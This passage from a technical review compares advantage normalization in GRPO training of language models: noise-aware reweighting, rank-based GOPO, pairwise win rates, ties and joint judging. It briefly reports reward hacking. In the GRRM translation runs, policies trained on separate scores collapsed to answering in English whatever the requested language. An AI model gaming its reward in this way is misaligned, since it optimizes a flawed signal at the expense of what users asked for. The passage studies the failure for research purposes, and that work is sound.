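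Pan and colleagues tested their reward model on three datasets of rated responses. They ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured how well the model predicted the ratings of the more certain half. It beat all the alternatives, explaining 54% of the variance in ratings on the HelpSteer dataset, compared with 53% for the best alternative and 40% for an ensemble. In the abstract they mention less reward hacking and better alignment, but they train no policy and leave online training to later work. The method also needs numerical ratings for calibration, which ordinary preference comparisons do not provide.

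### Versions for right-or-wrong rewards

The same kind of weight has a simple form when rewards are 1 or 0. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, consider answers that are right for the wrong reasons, or wrong despite mostly sound reasoning. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each observed reward is the opposite of the true one with probability p. If a share r̄ of the group has reward 1, the estimated true share is t = (r̄ − p)/(1 − 2p), limited to between 0 and 1. The weight that brings the z-scored advantages closest to the true ones, in squared error, is

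w = (1 − 2p) · √(t(1 − t) / (r̄(1 − r̄)))

This is again the correlation between observed and true rewards. With p = 0.15 and eight responses, it is 0.70 when four are right and zero when only one is right or only one is wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives a single right answer its largest possible advantage, 2.65, while S-GRPO ignores the group. Ignoring the group is sensible if the right answer was a lucky guess but harmful if it was the first real success on a hard problem.

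In the researchers' own runs on mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% accuracy with S-GRPO and 46.3% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0% with S-GRPO and 51.5% with GRPO. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, GRPO made no progress in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate rates on held-out problems for wrongly accepted answers, a, and wrongly rejected answers, b. It corrects the observed reward r to (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true reward on average. Because this correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, z-scoring cancels it. The method therefore replaces the z-score's divisor with an estimate of the true spread, which it calculates by subtracting the variance that the errors add.

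| Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, accuracy | GRPO | Corrected reward, ordinary divisor | Corrected reward, corrected divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based reward model | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

The full correction did best with each reward model. But by the paper's argument, the first two columns describe the same method, apart from the tiny constant in the denominator. Their results differ by 3.65 points in the first row, probably because of chance variation between runs. That difference is larger than the full correction's gain over GRPO in either row.

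Correcting only the divisor would also work poorly for flat groups under a learned reward model. It removes the systematic shrinkage that noise causes, but it divides by a smaller number and adds no reliability weight. In the two groups with τ = 0.005, dividing by the true spread would give a typical advantage of 1.1 in the group with large true differences and 5.1 in the flat one.

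## Rank transforms and pairwise win rates

A reliability weight needs an estimate of how wrong each score is. A rank transform avoids the need for this estimate by keeping only the order of the responses in a group and discarding the distances between their scores. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), from Choi and colleagues, samples groups and updates the policy as GRPO does, but computes the advantages from ranks.

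### Advantages from ranks

GOPO sorts a group's G responses by reward-model score. The response with rank ρ, counting from 1 for the highest score, gets the advantage

A = 2 − (ρ − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

The best response always gets +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. The two CLIPScore groups both get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.01, as it does under z-scoring. The scores in both groups happen to be evenly spaced, so these advantages are the z-scores multiplied by 1.49.

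GOPO therefore amplifies near-ties more than z-scoring does. The mean squared advantage is 1 under z-scoring and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO. The GOPO value is 4 for a group of two, 1.71 for a group of eight and close to 4/3 for large groups. In a group of eight, the root-mean-square advantage is therefore √1.71 = 1.31 times as large as under z-scoring. Every group of a given size has the same total squared advantage, so a group with nearly equal rewards influences the batch as much as a group with large real differences.

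Ranks limit the damage from an extreme score. In the earlier group with a mistaken score of 10, z-scoring gives the best of the other seven responses −0.27, while GOPO gives it +1.43. Ranks also stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as stretching the top of the scale, whereas z-scores stay the same only under shifts and constant scaling. With ranks, the units of the reward and the size of ε don't matter.

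But ranking can amplify noise in groups where z-scoring would not. Suppose seven responses are equally good and score within a thousandth of a point of one another, while the eighth is clearly bad and scores 3 points lower. Z-scoring gives the bad response −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. GOPO gives the bad response −2 and spreads the seven good ones from +2 to −1.43, so three of them get negative advantages and training discourages them. The differences among the seven good responses, which are only noise, account for two-thirds of the group's sum of squared advantages.

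In groups without such clusters, ranking barely changes the share of noise. For eight normally distributed scores, the correlation between ranks and scores averages about 0.95. In the earlier example with τ = 0.005, the correlation between advantage and true utility would fall from 0.89 to about 0.85 in the group with large true differences, and from 0.20 to about 0.19 in the flat group. Ranking does not reduce the effect of bias either. In the earlier example with bulleted lists, the four responses with lists take the top ranks and get an average advantage of +1.14, compared with +1 under z-scoring.

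### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarizing online posts, answering chat messages and following instructions. GPT-5 compared the trained models' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most of these criteria won the comparison.

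In the table, a win rate above 0.5 favours GOPO. The middle column averages the published win rates over checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with both methods at the same training step. For the last column, Choi and colleagues compared the GOPO checkpoint whose validation reward matched GRPO's best with the final GRPO policy.

| Model and task | Win rate at equal steps | Win rate at equal validation reward |
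|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, summaries | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4 billion, summaries | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1.7 billion, summaries | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 8 billion, chat | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 billion, chat | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1.7 billion, chat | 0.51 | not reported |

GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its responses at that point were about as good as GRPO's. This suggests that GOPO improves in much the same way as GRPO, but faster.

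Larger updates may be the reason. Choi and colleagues prove that, for given advantages, the variance of the update around its expected value is proportional to the mean squared advantage, so it is 1.71 times higher for GOPO with groups of eight. The KL divergence caused by a small step grows with the square of the step's length, and GOPO's KL divergence rose faster in their summarization runs. If they used Adam, it would have cancelled most of any constant increase in step size, but the reward term would still be about 1.31 times stronger relative to the KL penalty, as if they had cut β by a quarter.

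The GOPO experiments did not compare GOPO with a GRPO run whose advantages were 1.31 times larger, or compare the two methods at equal KL divergence. They used KL divergence only to decide when to stop training the larger models. Either comparison would show whether discarding the distances between scores helps or GRPO was training too slowly.

GOPO's higher validation reward is not evidence against overoptimization either, because it comes from the same reward model that the policy trains on. GPT-5's judgments are more independent, and they favour GOPO on average. On summaries, however, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from an average of 0.56 over the first 40% of training to 0.50 over the last 30%. The 8-billion-parameter model kept its lead.

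The instruction-following test uses a program, rather than a reward model or an AI judge, to check whether responses obey explicit constraints, such as avoiding commas. The best GOPO checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoint at every sampling temperature and came earlier in training. Choi and colleagues resampled responses with different seeds, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

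### When the order of close scores is reliable

Choi and colleagues deliberately amplify differences that they describe as "small but reliable". They contrast their method, GOPO, with methods that filter out prompts with little variance. They assume that reward models trained on comparisons predict the order of responses more reliably than the size of the gaps between them.

This is consistent with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which people prefer the higher-scoring response only 50.25% of the time at a gap of 0.01. That percentage measures how often people agree with the order, not how often the reward model gets it right. If one response is slightly better, a reward model with small enough errors will rank it first every time. But when the true gap is only a fifth of τ, noise reverses the order almost half the time. The argument therefore depends on τ being very small for similar responses.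 This is plausible when two responses share most of their text, since the reward model may then make mostly the same error on both.

The accuracy figures given earlier for close pairs are less encouraging, but those pairs were not sampled from one policy during training. A direct test would be to collect groups of responses at several stages of training, have a much stronger judge compare them, and plot the reward model's accuracy against the score gap. GOPO's equal spacing would make sense if accuracy stayed well above 50% at the smallest gaps. Choi and colleagues could also measure GOPO's lead separately on prompts with small and large spreads, or drop the flat groups from its batches and see whether GOPO learns more slowly.

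Even a perfectly reliable ranking may not justify a full-sized update. When people barely prefer the better of two responses, learning to produce it improves the policy very little, but the update moves the policy as far from its reference model as one that fixes a serious mistake.

### Old scores and new comparisons

Converting reward-model scores into win rates is a rank transform. Without ties, the response with rank ρ beats G − ρ of its G − 1 competitors, so its win rate is w = (G − ρ)/(G − 1), and GOPO's advantage equals 4(w − 1/2). The run in which *Pref-GRPO* converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and z-scored them was therefore equivalent to GOPO with advantages divided by 1.31. That conversion accounted for only a small part of the method's gain. It adds no information about the images beyond what the scores already contain.

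Comparing two responses directly can separate responses that tie when scored individually, because the judge sees both together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two responses directly and could answer "tie", only 3.9% tied. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs in which one response was better according to the reference standard. The direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Bradley–Terry reward models produce finely graded scores that rarely tie exactly, so direct comparison may help them less.

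*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares the two approaches in training on long-form writing. Policies trained on separate AI-judge scores reached an average overall score of 38.98, and those trained on comparisons of all pairs reached 46.25. Using tournaments instead raised the score by another 6.03 points. It also cut judge calls per prompt from 28 to 21, which matches three knockout tournaments among eight responses, and shortened training from 88.6 hours to 67.8. A single knockout leaves the four first-round losers tied, so the judge doesn't have to rank them against each other, but the comparison does not show that this caused the gain.

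New comparisons don't always help. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used an AI judge to compare 24 jokes per prompt, then used the z-scored ratings to weight the jokes in training. The model was no better than one fine-tuned on the ten highest-rated jokes for each prompt. Because the method reused a fixed set of jokes, this result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning with fresh samples.

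### What happens when the judge guesses

Flat groups can also occur with a pairwise judge that must always name a winner. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge guesses on every pair. Each response has an even chance of winning each of its seven comparisons, so its number of wins has a variance of 7/4 and its win rate has a variance of (7/4)/49 = 1/28. The group's win rates always average 0.5, so their typical spread is √(1/28), or about 0.19. Z-scoring divides each win rate's deviation from 0.5 by this spread, which multiplies the noise by about 5.3, and the squared advantages again add up to eight.

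Mean subtraction alone would preserve some of the evidence in these win rates that the comparisons are guesses. The win rates of eight strictly ordered responses have a standard deviation of 0.327, so a group of guesses would contribute, on average, a third as much squared advantage as a strictly ordered group. For G responses the ratio is 3/(G + 1), which is about 5% when G is 64.

This works only if each comparison is a separate judgment. Independent guesses contradict one another, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the contradictions pull win rates towards 0.5. Comparisons calculated from scores are always consistent, so even pure noise puts the responses in a strict order, with the full win-rate spread of 0.327. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can produce the same spread.

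### Ties

People often decline to choose between similar responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes, but 21.1% across those whose decisive votes were nearly evenly split.

Neither *Pref-GRPO*'s definition of a win rate nor GOPO's formula covers ties. If an implementation broke ties arbitrarily, eight different answers that a checker marked correct would get advantages from −2 to +2, whereas z-scoring would give them all zero.

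Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, let the judge declare ties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with eight answers per question. An automatic checker first identified the correct answers. An AI judge then read the correct ones together and sorted them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. If n answers are correct, an answer that ranks above b others and ties with c others gets

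(b + c/2)/(n − 1)

minus the average over the correct answers. If all the answers fall into one tier, this ranking reward is zero for every one of them. Jia and colleagues preserve ties because forcing an order would add artificial noise.

This also limits how much z-scoring can amplify the result. When all eight answers are correct and the judge uses more than one tier, the standard deviation σ ranges from 0.19, when one answer has its own tier and the other seven tie, to 0.327. The factor 1/σ therefore stays between 3.1 and 5.3, a narrow range like the one under right-or-wrong rewards. But one doubtful distinction by the judge is enough to turn a group with zero advantages into one with full-sized advantages.

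The main measure was the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer. It was 47.4% when the reward depended only on correctness, 52.3% when the same AI judge also scored each answer separately, and 54.7% with the tiers. The judge assigned the tiers by assessing the answers together, so the 2.4-point gain over separate scores could come from the comparison, the ties or both.

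Other methods treat uncertain comparisons differently:

- *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a judge that chooses among finished answers and can express no preference. It compares each pair in both orders, and if the verdicts disagree, the program picks the winner at random. In training, giving each response half a win would have the same average effect without the random variation.
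- *IRPM* (2026) reduces ties between separately scored responses by sampling eight scores for each response and averaging them. The tie rate fell from 8.2% to 0.47%. Averages of random scores rarely coincide even when two responses are equally good, so a lower tie rate alone doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.
- *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) estimates each response's strength with the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. It gives response i, with strength sᵢ, a probability of beating response j of exp(sᵢ)/(exp(sᵢ) + ν·exp(sⱼ)), where ν is greater than 1. If ν = 2, two equally strong responses tie a third of the time.

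The method in *Consistency Is Not Validity* subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. But it also subtracts a length penalty based on the z-scores of the responses' lengths. This penalty is as large when the responses differ by a few words as when they differ by hundreds, so it amplifies small length differences the way z-scoring rewards amplifies noise.

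### Judging the whole group and keeping the margins

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, the Group Relative Reward Model. It reads the source text and up to four translations, writes a comparison, then ranks and scores the translations. The table shows the percentage of translation pairs that judges ordered correctly when they scored translations separately or jointly. Random guessing gives about 40% on average and 45% on the hard set, which contains idioms, slang and specialist terms.

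| Judge | Six test sets, separate → joint | Hard set, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2 → 70.1 | 51.3 → 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 → 67.7 | 47.2 → 81.8 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge | 48.6 → 64.4 | 38.4 → 73.9 |

Joint judging made a large difference for every judge, but its advantage over an ordinary reward model was smaller. A Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences from the same data averaged 62.1%, 2.3 points below the trained joint judge, although it reached only 58.8% on the hard set.

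Separate judging often gave different translations the same top score. Gemini gave the maximum score to 28% to 64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it judged them separately, and to 22% to 40% when it judged them together. Identical scores give zero advantages, so Yang and colleagues think the main danger of separate judging is a missing signal rather than an amplified one.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter translator with groups of four. Another AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results out of 100.

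| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English into seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| Separate scores from a trained judge | 89.0 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| BLEURT (similarity to a human translation) | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| Joint scores from GRRM | 89.9 | 83.9 |

With the separate judge and the Bradley–Terry model, the translator tended to write English even when the prompt asked for another language. This did no harm when English was the target. The joint judge penalized such answers, although its training data covered only Chinese and English.

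Division by the standard deviation probably played no part in these failures. Yang and colleagues removed it when training their judge with reinforcement learning, and they say the translation runs used largely the same set-up. They also scaled the translation rewards to between 0 and 0.1 to reduce the gradients, and z-scoring would have cancelled that scaling. So reward hacking can be severe even when small differences are not amplified.

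Unlike a rank transform, this method keeps information about margins. During training, the judge receives one reward for ordering pairs correctly, including ties, and another for matching the reference gaps between scores. An exact match on the gap earns full credit, a gap off by one point earns 0.6, and a gap off by two points earns 0.2.

Two examples show why margins matter. In one group, an AI judge gave 10, 9 and 8 to translations that differed only in whether they said democracy depends on women's political "status", "role" or "clout". In another, a mistranslation turned a 25% discount into 75%, and the judge gave it 1 and the correct version 10. Mean subtraction gives the best translation +1 in the first group and +4.5 in the second. Z-scoring gives it +1.22 and +1, and GOPO would give it +2 in both.

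A program could also account for margins in win rates calculated from Bradley–Terry scores by averaging the formula's preference probabilities instead of counting each win as 1 and each loss as 0. For eight scores spaced 0.01 apart, the best response would get 0.51, 0.01 above the group's average. For scores spaced 1 apart, it would get 0.93. An outlier's win rate could not exceed 1, and differences between near-tied responses would stay small as long as the program did not divide by σ afterwards. This method requires the scores to be close to true log odds, which Choi and colleagues doubt.

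Yang and colleagues warn that joint judging may become less accurate for groups much larger than those in the judge's training data. It can also give a high score to the best of four bad translations. The judge needs only one pass per group, but it must write out its comparison, which takes longer than running an ordinary reward model.

### What GRPO optimizes when rewards depend on the group

Subtracting the group mean normally leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, because one response does not affect the rewards of the others. With win rates, or scores that a judge assigns jointly, it does affect them, so the direction can change. A November 2026 paper, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, works out the consequences for the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

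The paper proves that the expected update is a positive multiple of the gradient of

(a response's own reward) + α · (its effect on the other responses' rewards)

where α = −1/(G − 1). Maximizing the group's average reward would require α = +1. With a negative α, GRPO favours a response for lowering the others' rewards as well as for raising its own.

The clearest damage is to rewards for variety, because when two answers differ, both get the bonus, and subtracting the mean cancels part of it. GRPO keeps none of such a pairwise bonus's true weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight. One experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With two samples per question, the GRPO-trained model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before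 training to 0.49. The paper's corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward and reduced the error to 0.08.

Win rates always add up to G/2, so no policy can raise the group's average. Team-GRPO would therefore give every response an advantage of zero, removing the competition that makes win rates useful for training. The paper calls GRPO's treatment of win rates "harmless alone", but if a trainer adds them to another reward, GRPO gives them G/(G − 1) times their intended weight, or 14% too much in a group of eight. The same applies to Jia and colleagues' ranking reward, which always adds up to zero.

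Win rates still change the objective, because they train the policy to beat its own current responses, while mean subtraction on raw scores trains it to raise its expected score. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, B scores slightly below the policy's average but has an average win rate of 0.7, counting ties as half a win. GOPO gives it an average advantage of +0.8. Ranking therefore shares z-scoring's bias towards answers that win often but by small margins, even when the reward model makes no errors.

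The target also changes as the policy improves, and the paper shows that this kind of competitive update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. The policy can still move towards the best response if the judge's preferences put all responses in one order, but it may never settle if those preferences form a cycle. Because the average win rate is always 0.5, plotting it during training shows neither progress nor overoptimization, so the trainer needs a separate measure of quality.
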